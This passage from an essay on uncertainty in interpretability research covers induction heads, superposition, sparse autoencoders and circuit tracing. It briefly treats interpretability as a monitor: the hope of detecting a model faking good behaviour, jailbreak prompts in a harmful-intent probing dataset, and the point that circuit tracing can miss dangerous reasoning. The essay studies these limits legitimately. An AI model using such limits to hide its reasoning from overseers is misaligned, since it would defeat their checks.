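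The other three arguments were meant to connect these results to large models. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that passed the test on random sequences and also performed more abstract tasks. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another matched invented phrases by type. At "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish", which is also a month followed by an animal, and not to "grey bird". On a range of similar problems, it put about 65% of its attention on the correct positions. Olsson and colleagues labelled these examples "Plausibility", with no word for strength.

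For the mechanistic argument, the researchers worked out from the weights of a small model how an induction head operates, and inferred that it should help with prediction. They considered this strong evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models, and medium evidence in large ones. They rated the evidence that the heads account for most in-context learning "Weak, Mechanistic" for both sizes, because they could rule out rival mechanisms only in a very small model.

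Finally, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" extrapolates from small models to large ones. All its measurements looked similar in both, so the simplest guess was that the mechanism was the same too. The paper labels this evidence "Analogy" and warns that large models have more heads available, which could support mechanisms that small models have too few heads to implement.

### Problems with "Medium"

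Olsson and colleagues never defined "Strong", "Medium" or "Weak", and they gave no probabilities. They also used the labels inconsistently. They labelled the ablation evidence that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning in small models with MLPs "Medium, Causal", but in the text they called the same evidence "only suggestive".

The argument from timing has a more serious inconsistency. The researchers had 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model. They noted that with so few points to compare, it is less surprising for two changes to coincide, so the coincidence is weaker evidence. Yet they label the evidence "Medium, Correlational" for both small and large models. The timing argument is also the only one they rate above "Weak" for the majority claim in large models, so the summary label for the paper's main hypothesis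 depends on a rating that doesn't reflect their own doubt.

It's also unclear how they combined the arguments. The heading of the summary grid describes it as showing the strongest argument for each sub-claim, while the text calls it the sum of the evidence. Several independent medium arguments could amount to a strong case if evidence adds up, but not if only the strongest argument counts. Taking the strongest argument also hides disagreement, since a cell would still read "Strong" if one strong argument supported the claim and another argument counted against it.

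The column heading "Large" partly indicates which set of models a network belonged to, rather than its size alone. The full-scale series starts at 13 million parameters, and one of its models has six layers and the same width as the largest small models, though most of the series is much bigger.

The strength of evidence is different from the probability that a claim is true, so a definition in terms of probability would not be a simple replacement. The same medium evidence that leaves an already likely claim very likely may leave a far-fetched one improbable. The grid covers only the evidence, so readers have to look in the prose to learn whether the authors believe their hypothesis. There, they call their case "relatively strong, though not conclusive".

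The second word in each label is more useful than the first. Anyone can check whether the evidence is "correlational", and a researcher who reads that word knows to ablate induction heads in a large model next.

### Later tests in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, did this with two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They followed up evidence that Olsson and colleagues had labelled "Plausibility", and complained that nobody had verified it by experiment. But they measured few-shot accuracy rather than the difference in loss between two positions.

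Llama-3-8B was 91.3% accurate on a task where it saw ten labelled examples and then had to tell whether four letters repeated a pair, as in X H X H. When Crosbie and Shutova ablated the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, accuracy fell to 59.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 85.9%. They also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, which suggests that most of the damage came from losing the induction pattern. On standard language tasks, ablation removed much of the benefit of having examples.

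In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which other researchers had already described. A function vector is a compact encoding of a task, such as "translate into French". To find the heads that produce it, Yin and Steinhardt gave a model examples with the answers shuffled, so that it could no longer infer the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on examples with the correct answers. If the model recovered the right answer, the head must have been supplying information about the task.

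Of 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, seven had no overlap between the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads. The two properties were still correlated, and function-vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90% of all heads. Ablating the top induction heads may therefore also damage the function-vector mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, to separate the effects of the two. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. They concluded that few-shot learning depends mainly on function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

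Crosbie and Shutova didn't separate the two kinds of head, so some of the loss they measured may have come from heads that do both jobs. Their experiment with blocked attention is stronger evidence because it disabled only the induction pattern. Still, a function-vector head might need to attend to the same tokens to identify the task. The tasks differed too, and copying may matter more for artificial letter patterns than for ordinary language.

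Yin and Steinhardt's result only partly refutes the 2022 paper, because the paper's grid wasn't about few-shot accuracy. When they instead measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This somewhat supports the sub-claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, as Olsson and colleagues defined it, in large models, but it doesn't show that they contribute the majority.

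Yin and Steinhardt's results conflict most with the grid for small models. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the difference in loss no more than removing random heads. Olsson and colleagues had given one of their most confident labels, "Strong, Causal", to the sub-claim that induction heads contribute in small models with MLPs. The experiments aren't equivalent, since Yin and Steinhardt used different models and spared the heads that did both jobs.

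Olsson and colleagues gave one assumption no evidence label, and it caused more trouble than any of the six cells. When they introduced the two meanings of in-context learning, they remarked in passing that general loss "on average correlates with" performance on specific tasks. Yin and Steinhardt found that the two measures capture very different things, and they recommend calling the 2022 measure "token-loss difference" to avoid confusion.

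Olsson and colleagues warned that the mechanism behind in-context learning might keep changing after the early window, even while their score for it stayed constant. Yin and Steinhardt's later results support this warning. In the models whose training they could follow, induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads.

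Yin and Steinhardt also labelled their findings, using a simpler system. A table at the start of their paper marks each of five findings with a tick if the experiments directly show it or a wavy line if the results only suggest it. Four have ticks. The fifth, that function-vector heads perform more complex or abstract computations than induction heads, has a wavy line and is described as "Speculation". Two grades carry less information than three, but here the caption defines them, and a reader can check whether an experiment supports each tick.

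### Epistemic status and reasoning transparency

For years before the induction-heads paper, writers on internet forums had been rating their own confidence in an "epistemic status", a note at the top of a post about how sure the author is and why. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects examples. One author says they drew on only five consulting projects, and another says they spent about five hours on the original work.

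The practice started with fixed categories, according to a comment by quanticle on Raemon's August 2018 post *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, which proposed adding a menu of such labels to LessWrong. The blogger muflax marked posts as strongly believed, partially believed or not believed. The essayist gwern replaced these tags with a list of probability words adapted from American intelligence reports. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, then switched to free text, which encouraged other people to write witty labels.

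Raemon's menu had three labels: "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative". Quanticle supported fixed labels because they let readers compare posts, and argued that any loss of nuance hurts the writer but helps the reader. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, compared them to a multiple-choice test in which every answer is slightly wrong. A third, ESRogs, asked whether Raemon had tried the labels on a sample of existing posts, and Raemon had not. The same check would be easy to run on "Strong", "Medium" and "Weak". Several researchers could independently label the same experiments, and their disagreements would show how much the choice of label depends on the researcher.

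A status note also changes what people are willing to publish. In *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, Zuegel (2018) admits adopting the notes as a "hack" for sharing half-baked ideas, but also considers them honest and useful. Olsson and colleagues had a similar aim when they proposed their norm, although the work they were reporting was far more developed.

Their labels most closely resemble the advice in *Reasoning Transparency*, a guide Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2017 for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser complained that many scientific papers reveal little about how confident their authors are in different claims. He asks writers to state, for each major claim, how confident they are and what kind of support they have, which are also the two parts of the label "Medium, Correlational".

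Muehlhauser's kinds of support are more candid than those in most papers. They include careful study of research the writer feels qualified to judge, shallow skimming of research the writer can barely assess, and a vague impression from conversations. The guide recommends phrases like "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which a journal would rarely print, and suggests using probabilities where precision is worth the effort. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser wrote that a list of about 70 research reviews was fairly complete, then explained in a footnote that this meant 70% confidence of having missed fewer than five that met certain conditions. A reader could check that statement by searching for missing reviews, but could not check a rating of "Medium" this way.

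Olsson and colleagues credit the idea of separate arguments to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They also thank Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, who both write regularly on LessWrong, for correspondence that helped clarify their thinking. The forum habit may therefore have influenced the labels too, but neither these contacts nor the resemblance proves it.

### How readers understand words for uncertainty

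The best evidence on how people read such labels comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a fixed set of terms, each with an official probability range. "Very likely" means more than 90%. When the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked members of the public what probability the term conveyed, the average answer was 62%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

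Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found the same tendency to interpret the terms as closer to the middle of the scale. People's estimates still departed from the official ranges when they had the definitions in front of them. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print the numbers next to the words, and to let authors narrow the range where the data allowed, as in "Likely (65%–75%)".

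Adam Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* reports on an online quiz that more than 5,000 people took. They disagreed most about "realistic possibility", which British intelligence analysts officially use for a probability of 40–50%. Asked which of two phrases meant the higher probability, they split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen", but nobody ranked "almost no chance" above "will happen". The participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical. If interpretability researchers are similar, they will agree that "Strong" means stronger evidence than "Medium" but not on how much stronger.

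Wording can also affect whether people trust the source. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025), a news report, describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in Britain. When the IPCC called an outcome "unlikely", people tended to think scientists were divided or the prediction was extreme. In other research, adding words that express uncertainty to an estimate reduced people's trust in the estimate but not in its source.

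The journalist Ezra Klein suspects that a hedge can make readers less cautious. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he imagined a post with "epistemic status, 60%" above 5,000 words of aggressive argument. Readers might become more cautious, or they might decide that such a self-critical author must be right. He thought numbers made this worse, because an estimate of 1 in 30 looks more convincing than "a low but real chance" even when the author has no data. *Epistemic status* warns that writers, too, may feel that one note at the top has dealt with the problem, and recommends repeating the uncertainty in the body of the post.

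The case for printing numbers is stronger than the case against, because Budescu ran experiments while Klein described an impression. But Budescu asked members of the public about forecasts, whereas a label on an interpretability paper is mostly for specialists and grades evidence instead of predicting an event. The climate research is a good reason to doubt that everyone understands "Medium" the same way, but it can't show how large the misunderstanding is.

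### What happens to hedges in citations

Most people learn about a paper's claims from someone else's summary, so a label does little good if other authors drop it when they cite the work. The grid is especially hard to cite because it contains six judgements and a citation usually has room for one.

Crosbie and Shutova gave a fair summary of the original claim. They wrote that Olsson and colleagues "provided initial evidence that induction heads might be an underlying mechanism" of in-context learning. They also gave the 2022 definition and explained that their own was different.

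Yin and Steinhardt were less consistent. In their introduction, they write that earlier researchers "hypothesized" induction heads to be the primary mechanism. A page later, they write that Olsson and colleagues studied them "as the mechanism behind ICL" (in-context learning), and later still they include the 2022 paper in the work "establishing" them as the key mechanism. They also cite that paper for the prevailing view of few-shot learning, although Olsson and colleagues deliberately did not use few-shot learning as their measure. They describe the paper's initial evidence as coming from small attention-only models with one to three layers, although its 34 models had up to 40 layers. Some of these changes make the original claim sound stronger and others make its evidence sound narrower, and both make the later result look like a more complete reversal.

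This happened in a careful paper with a long explanation of the difference between the two definitions. Steinhardt had even corresponded with Olsson and colleagues while they were writing. Writers who know about a hedge can still leave it out of some sentences.

The original paper, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", already claims more in its discussion of safety than its table of evidence supports. It says the work suggests that induction heads are the primary mechanism of in-context learning "at least in small models". The table rates the evidence as strong only for small models without MLPs. For small models with MLPs, which are closer to the models people use, the table rates the evidence "Medium" and the text calls it "only suggestive".

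Chughtai and colleagues made a similar change by treating the anecdotal evidence for universality in *Zoom In* as a demonstration. Olsson and colleagues, who included Olah, cited the same work more carefully, saying it had found that "at least some families" of well-understood neurons recur across networks, and that the same circuits "appear to" implement them.

These citations suggest that a qualification is more likely to be kept when it is part of a sentence than when it is a label beside it, though they are too few to show how often hedges get lost. Crosbie and Shutova could easily repeat "might be", but to repeat "Medium, Correlational" they would have had to choose a cell and explain the grid.

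## Sections on limitations, open questions and negative results

Strength-of-evidence labels apply only to the evidence that authors have. Circuits-style papers therefore often add separate sections, with titles such as "Limitations" or "Open Questions", on what the authors never examined and what they tried without success. These sections tend to mix limitations, open questions and negative results.

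A limitation restricts a claim. If authors say they tested only small models, readers shouldn't assume the result holds in large ones. An open question is a topic for future work, and it may not weaken any claim in the paper. A negative result is a finding that a method failed or that an expected effect did not appear.

The researcher who studied neuron 212 could report a limitation, an open question and a negative result. The limitation is that she looked at only twenty sentences. An open question could be whether the neuron also responds to the French word "bleu". Only the negative result required an experiment, the ablation that made her delete her claim.

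### A score that did not grow with the model

Near the end of their paper on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues included a section called "Unexplained Curiosities". The main one concerned their in-context learning score, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. After the early period of training in which induction heads form, models had about the same score whether they had two layers or 13 billion parameters. This was odd because in-context learning had become famous through GPT-3, a very large model.

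The researchers checked whether their choice of positions had caused the effect. They compared the last token in the context, number 8,192, with many earlier ones, and the models still differed very little. Under some definitions, small models scored slightly higher. The researchers also found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens of a text. After that, all the models improve by roughly the same amount. The researchers called this result "strange" rather than "shocking" because the later improvement might be harder for a large model, which starts from a lower loss.

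Olsson and colleagues found that a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model got the same in-context learning score. They presented this as a puzzle for later, but it was also a reason to doubt the score, which probably misses much of what people mean by in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments supported this doubt three years later. Olsson and colleagues did not account for the problem in their grid of evidence labels.

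### Fourteen questions about superposition

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) kept their limitations and open questions further apart. They tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, can happen, using small networks whose true features they knew in advance. Each network compressed a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx, then approximated x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

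One of these networks had to fit five features into two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, it stored the two most important and left out the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. The overlap causes errors because one active feature makes others look slightly active. But rare features seldom appear together, and ReLU removes many of the small errors.

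This proved that superposition can happen. In a section titled "To What Extent Does Superposition Exist in Real Models?", the researchers discussed whether it does happen in networks that people use. Their best evidence was that the toy networks agreed with four observations about real ones:

- Neurons that respond to several unrelated things exist in many networks.
- They often occur in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning.
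- In InceptionV1, they are more common in later layers, where features are presumably rarer.
- In the researchers' experience, they are especially common in the first MLP layer of language models.

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes superposition as likely to occur in real networks, but expresses much less confidence that the toy networks' geometric patterns and learning dynamics will also appear there.

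This limitation is useful because it separates the results readers might rely on from those they shouldn't. But the four observations are weaker support than they look. Researchers originally proposed superposition to explain neurons with several meanings, so it isn't surprising that a model of superposition produces such neurons. A rival explanation might also account for them.

The "Open Questions" section has fourteen entries, and some are much easier to act on than others. One is a request for exact mathematical solutions, and an outside researcher had already solved a very small case in a comment printed with the paper. Another is whether the researchers are "measuring the maximally principled things", which suggests no particular experiment. A third is how realistic the toy models are, which restates the main limitation as a question. The first entry is whether a statistical test could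 detect superposition. A good answer would have been valuable in 2026, when Cammarata and others were still arguing about how much superposition real networks contain.

### Sparse autoencoders as a way out

Elhage, Hume and colleagues cared about superposition because they hoped to list every feature in a model. With a complete list, they could make claims about everything the model might do, for instance that its features for deception play no part in certain circuits. Superposition hides features from anyone who looks at neurons one at a time.

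"Toy Models of Superposition" describes "three ways out" of superposition. Researchers could train models that have no superposition. They could take an ordinary model and find an overcomplete basis, which has more feature directions than the model has neurons. Or they could combine the two, by changing the model so that its features are easier to find.

The second approach did not affect the model's performance, but *Toy Models of Superposition* lists several difficulties with it. Researchers would not know how many features to look for. The resulting features would be "virtual neurons" rather than parts of the actual network. For a large model, researchers might need to analyse millions of neurons over billions of tokens and search for at least a thousand times as many features as neurons. Leask and colleagues later compared SAEs of different sizes and found that not knowing how many features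 to look for was a serious problem.

Outside researchers soon tried the approach, and a later version of the paper notes that Lee Sharkey and colleagues had some early success using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to recover the features of toy models. Anthropic applied SAEs to a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and researchers then extended the method to production models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

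In a toy model, researchers can compare the features an SAE finds with the true ones. This check made the toy results convincing, but it is impossible in a language model, where nobody knows the true features. Researchers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations, how few features they used and whether people could make sense of those features. Few tested whether SAEs helped with a task that someone outside interpretability would care about. A group that reviewed the literature around the start of 2025 found few successes on such tasks and knew of only one paper reporting a failure.

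### The DeepMind team's negative result

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a failure. They had put a lot of work into SAEs. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting whether a model is faking good behaviour, SAEs should already make something new possible.

They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in prompts, including kinds of prompt not seen in training. They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe uses every dimension of a model's activations, so it can pick up coincidences in its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features should have to rely on the relevant concepts.

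The training data combined harmful requests from one dataset with harmless requests from another. To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to trick a model into complying. They also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the request contained. They kept two jailbreaks and two of these harmless rewrites out of the training data, and combined them with requests from other datasets to create a test set of unfamiliar prompts. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar examples.

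The probes read activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

The best probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fit it and did well on new prompts of the same kind. But it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds of prompts, where the researchers had expected it to do better. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

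Another comparison suggests that SAEs were losing relevant information. Training a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, instead of the activations themselves, lowered its performance by less than 0.003 points on familiar prompts. On unfamiliar prompts, performance fell by 0.048 points with the original SAE and 0.039 with one trained further on chat data.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. They noted that this was slightly unfair to the SAEs, because the linear probe benefited from a dataset that the SAEs had helped to clean.

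Smith and colleagues could not tell why the SAE probes had failed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly on this task. The SAEs might have missed the right concepts or learned imprecise versions of them, which better training could fix. Or they might have represented the misleading coincidences just as clearly as the real signal. The experiment shows that these SAEs did worse on an important task than an alternative that needs less compute, but it doesn't show that the approach as a whole is mistaken.

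The team nevertheless decided to give basic research on SAEs a lower priority, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They said their probing results alone would not have justified this, but other groups had found similar problems with probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods without SAEs could match them even on tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as finding accidental patterns in data. Some of these researchers had posted earlier results a few months before, and *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* described the new results as "now substantially more negative".

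### Replies to the negative result

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that DeepMind had misjudged what its experiment tested. He argued that even if an SAE broke a model's activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought that was worth testing, but that a failure counted against interpretability in general as much as against SAEs. He suggested that a fairer test of SAEs would let a person read the features and rule out those that look irrelevant.

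One of the study's authors replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so if a linear probe can find it and an SAE can't, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. The author repeated that the team had changed its mind because of many results together, and argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not have been so hard to find uses for them.

Marks's objection shows that the experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs find a model's true features. But the result still matters for the decision to stop prioritising SAEs, because that decision was about how researchers should spend their time, and a method that needs fewer resources did better.

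Researchers who continued with SAEs responded partly by fixing known faults. One is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on cases that more specific features cover. For example, a feature for American cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles. Smith and colleagues themselves praised a new design, the Matryoshka SAE, for reducing this problem.

Others lowered their expectations. In the discussion with Marks, one of the study's authors described SAEs as a useful way to make partial sense of activations, much like a clustering algorithm, and no longer as a way to discover the directions a model really uses. Marks agreed, and added that the many people who had valued SAEs as a step towards a complete and accurate list of a model's features probably did have a lot to reconsider. *Toy Models of Superposition* had described finding an overcomplete basis as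 a way to get such a list. Less than a year after the discussion, Arora and colleagues' success with ordinary neurons also weakened the original reason for looking beyond neurons.

### What circuit tracing leaves out

In the same month as the DeepMind result, Anthropic published a method that uses a relative of the SAE to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models.

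The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network with 30 million features that stand in for the model's MLP neurons. Replacing the neurons with this network gives a "replacement model" that behaves approximately like the original. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows the active features and how strongly each one influences the others and the final answer. They removed the less important parts of the graph and grouped similar features by hand.

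Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California instead. The model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

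Before presenting any results, Lindsey and colleagues warned that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They said that their examples were successes, chosen because they had found something interesting, and showed only that a mechanism exists in some cases. For instance, they found that Claude activates features for possible rhymes before it starts writing the next line of a poem, but in only about half the poems they examined.

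The figure of a quarter is valuable because a reader who saw only the successes would assume that the method usually works. But it's a rough estimate, which the researchers say is hard to quantify, and it depends on what they found satisfying and which prompts they happened to try.

The more technical limitations explain many of the failures. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one token instead of another. When Claude answered a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that it chose (B) because it had attended to the correct option, but not how it determined that the option was correct, which is the interesting part.

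The transcoder also fails to reproduce some of the model's activity. The graph represents the missing part with error nodes, which nobody can interpret. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malware with scrambled spelling, error nodes made up almost the whole graph over the scrambled words, and they couldn't trace why Claude refused.

Other features were too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

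The replacement model may also get the right answer in a different way from the original. In a companion paper on the method, the researchers changed features in both models and compared the effects. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew over later layers. Some of the checks in the main paper were also weaker than they appear. The technique for changing features guarantees that certain effects in earlier layers will match the graph, so a match there is not evidence that the graph is right. Lindsey and colleagues point this out and put most weight on changes in the original model's output, such as the switch to "Sacramento".

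They concluded that if they used their method to search a model for dangerous reasoning and found none, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe, because there was a significant chance that the method had missed it.

### A replication on a known mechanism

Anthropic had tested its circuit tracing method on a model that outsiders could not inspect. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested it on GPT-2 Small, which anyone can download, using a task that other researchers had already partly explained. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model must continue with a number greater than 11. The earlier researchers had found MLP neurons that together lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise the scores of later ones.

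The Goodfire team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and made a graph for this one prompt. They then varied the starting year and measured how much each important feature raised or lowered the score of every possible answer.

They found many relevant features without the laborious experiments that the original discovery required. Some promoted larger numbers, as expected, but others did not fit the known mechanism as neatly. One of the most influential features promoted years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would support "62" as an answer even when the war began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, which looks more like looking up an answer in a table than comparing two numbers. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones and, in ordinary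 text, responded most strongly just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

Goodfire considered this a successful replication with some unexplained differences. It acknowledged choosing the clearest and most interesting features by hand, and said that combining graphs from many prompts might give a cleaner result. For several features, the scores did not match the examples of text that activated them most strongly, and the researchers did not know why. The earlier explanation of the task was partial, so the new results can't be fully checked against it. Still, the narrow features resemble the over-specific ones Anthropic had warned about.

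Outside use also revealed limitations that were less obvious at first. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets anyone make these graphs for open models. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire, later reviewed findings from such tools. Several teams had reproduced the basic results. In the small model Gemma 2 2B, for instance, the path from Dallas to Austin again ran through Texas, alongside a shortcut that skipped that step.

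But the group also concluded that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers had presented evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task showed separate features for particular combinations of numbers, with no sign of the helix. Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. A replacement model can therefore give the right answers while misrepresenting the original model's general method.

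### Whether admitting a limitation costs anything

A sceptic could object that authors can write a limitations section in an afternoon, without running an experiment or weakening their title, and that the section protects them. If the result later fails, they can point to the sentence in which they said it might, even though readers who saw only the abstract have already believed the result.

Some sentences deserve this criticism. Olsson and colleagues wrote that, as in any empirical study, "a large number of subtle confounds or alternative hypotheses are possible". This is true of almost every published experiment, so readers learn nothing from it about this one, though the paper does discuss specific alternatives elsewhere. Caveats can also have little effect on readers. *Toy Models of Superposition* openly raised the question of how realistic its models were, yet much of the field went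 on to treat superposition as an established fact about real networks.

Stating limitations is usually defended as a way to show other researchers what to test. This works when the limitation is specific, but nobody can design an experiment around "subtle confounds". One specific limitation is that circuit tracing ignores how attention patterns form, and researchers have since proposed a version of the method that includes attention. Another is the difficulty of knowing how many features to look for, which gave Leask and colleagues something they could measure.

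Stating a specific limitation can also disadvantage a paper's authors. Anthropic has an interest in tools that show its models to be safe, but Lindsey and colleagues wrote that a clean result from their tool would mean little. Anyone who later cited such a result as proof of safety would be contradicting the people who built the method.

Negative results are harder to produce for show, because somebody has to do the work and report that it failed. The DeepMind team built datasets, trained new SAEs and gave them several chances to do well before reporting that the simpler method performed better. The report also changed what the team did next, which a limitations section rarely does. It may have helped that the team published it as a collection of informal notes that they did not think suited a paper. Google DeepMind's first update of this kind had also included negative results. The forum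 LessWrong then curated the report, partly because it reported negative results.

A rule requiring a limitations section can't easily ensure that the section is good. ACL, the main NLP conference, made the section compulsory in 2023, but a generic sentence about confounds would satisfy the requirement. Distill's worksheet also asked reviewers to judge the quality of the discussion, which they can do only if they know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

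Researchers can also collect limitations for a whole field, so that readers needn't rely on each paper's authors to be candid. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a long agenda by Sharkey and others, does this, and Smith and colleagues referred their readers to it for a fuller account of the problems with SAEs. The joint review of circuit tracing did something similar for a single method. The people who listed its faults included the method's inventors and researchers from other organisations who had tried to use it.

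## Margin notes, glossaries and comments printed with the paper

Circuits-style papers inherited a page layout from the journal Distill that lets authors put a qualification right next to the claim it limits, rather than in a limitations section, which usually comes near the end. Distill's guide to the format describes a main column of text with a gutter on the right for "marginalia, asides, and footnotes". Authors can also attach numbered footnotes that open when the reader hovers over the number, and citations work the same way. Phones have no room for a gutter, so its contents interrupt the main text. The layout has spread beyond the journal. For example, Distill for R Markdown's *Distill Basics* explains how to add the same hovering footnotes and gutter notes to documents written with R Markdown, a publishing tool popular with statisticians.

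Distill's guide suggests using the margin for asides or to mark text as optional. This suits a joke or the source of a picture, but authors also use notes for facts that affect how much a reader should trust a result. One way to tell these uses apart is to ask whether skipping the note would leave a reader with a false belief.

### Notes and glossaries that define terms

Many notes only explain a word. Olah and colleagues, for example, define "direction" and "circuit" in notes to their claims about features and circuits, and refer the reader to a glossary at the end. A newcomer who skips these notes might be confused, but not misled. The same is true of notes about sources, such as the one where they say they could not find out who first translated Schwann's claims about cells.

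The glossary defines a feature as any "scalar function of the input", meaning a single number computed from the input, and adds that the features in the essay are directions. It separately defines a "meaningful feature" as one that genuinely responds to something people can describe, such as a curve. The claim that features correspond to directions is therefore true by definition, but an experiment could refute the claim that these features are typically meaningful. Readers who skip the glossary could easily miss this distinction.

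*Toy Models of Superposition* also uses a note to qualify a definition. Its working definition of a feature is a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron. In the note, the researchers concede that this definition is unhelpful for features they only hypothesise about or observe in superposition, which they describe as much more common. Because superposition is the paper's subject, its central term would seem better defined than it is without the note.

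### Notes that qualify a result

Olah and colleagues used a note to explain a simplification in their pictures of weights. Many neurons in InceptionV1 receive their input in two steps. The first step, with weights A, compresses the previous layer's activations x into fewer numbers, and the second, with weights B, detects a spatial pattern in them. The network applies ReLU between the two steps, so it computes B·ReLU(Ax). The pictures show the product BA, which leaves out the ReLU.

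Suppose the first step gives −2 and the second multiplies it by −3. The combined weights predict that the neuron will receive 6, but in the real network ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the neuron receives 0. The essay says readers can literally read algorithms off the weights, so anyone who skips the note will mistake an approximation for what the network actually computes. This matters less for curve neurons, because several of the arguments about them don't depend on these pictures.

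A note about dog heads is harder to excuse. The main text presents the separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads as surprising, because the network could have just detected a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. But in a note, Olah and colleagues add that parts of heads also influence the later dog-head neurons without going through either pathway. They don't say how strong this influence is. The network may therefore also be detecting the jumble to some extent, and a reader who skips the note would believe that it isn't.

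The most candid note is in the paper on induction heads. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. The model got better at predicting sequences that had already appeared, such as "The Dursleys", but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". In the note, the researchers call the passage "a single piece of anecdata" and direct readers to a more systematic analysis. Shortly afterwards, they conclude in the main text that the changes are exactly what one would expect if induction heads contributed the majority of in-context learning.

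Given the note, that conclusion looks too strong, but a reader who skipped the note would probably not be badly misled. The main text already describes the comparison as qualitative and anecdotal, and it clearly uses one paragraph of one book.

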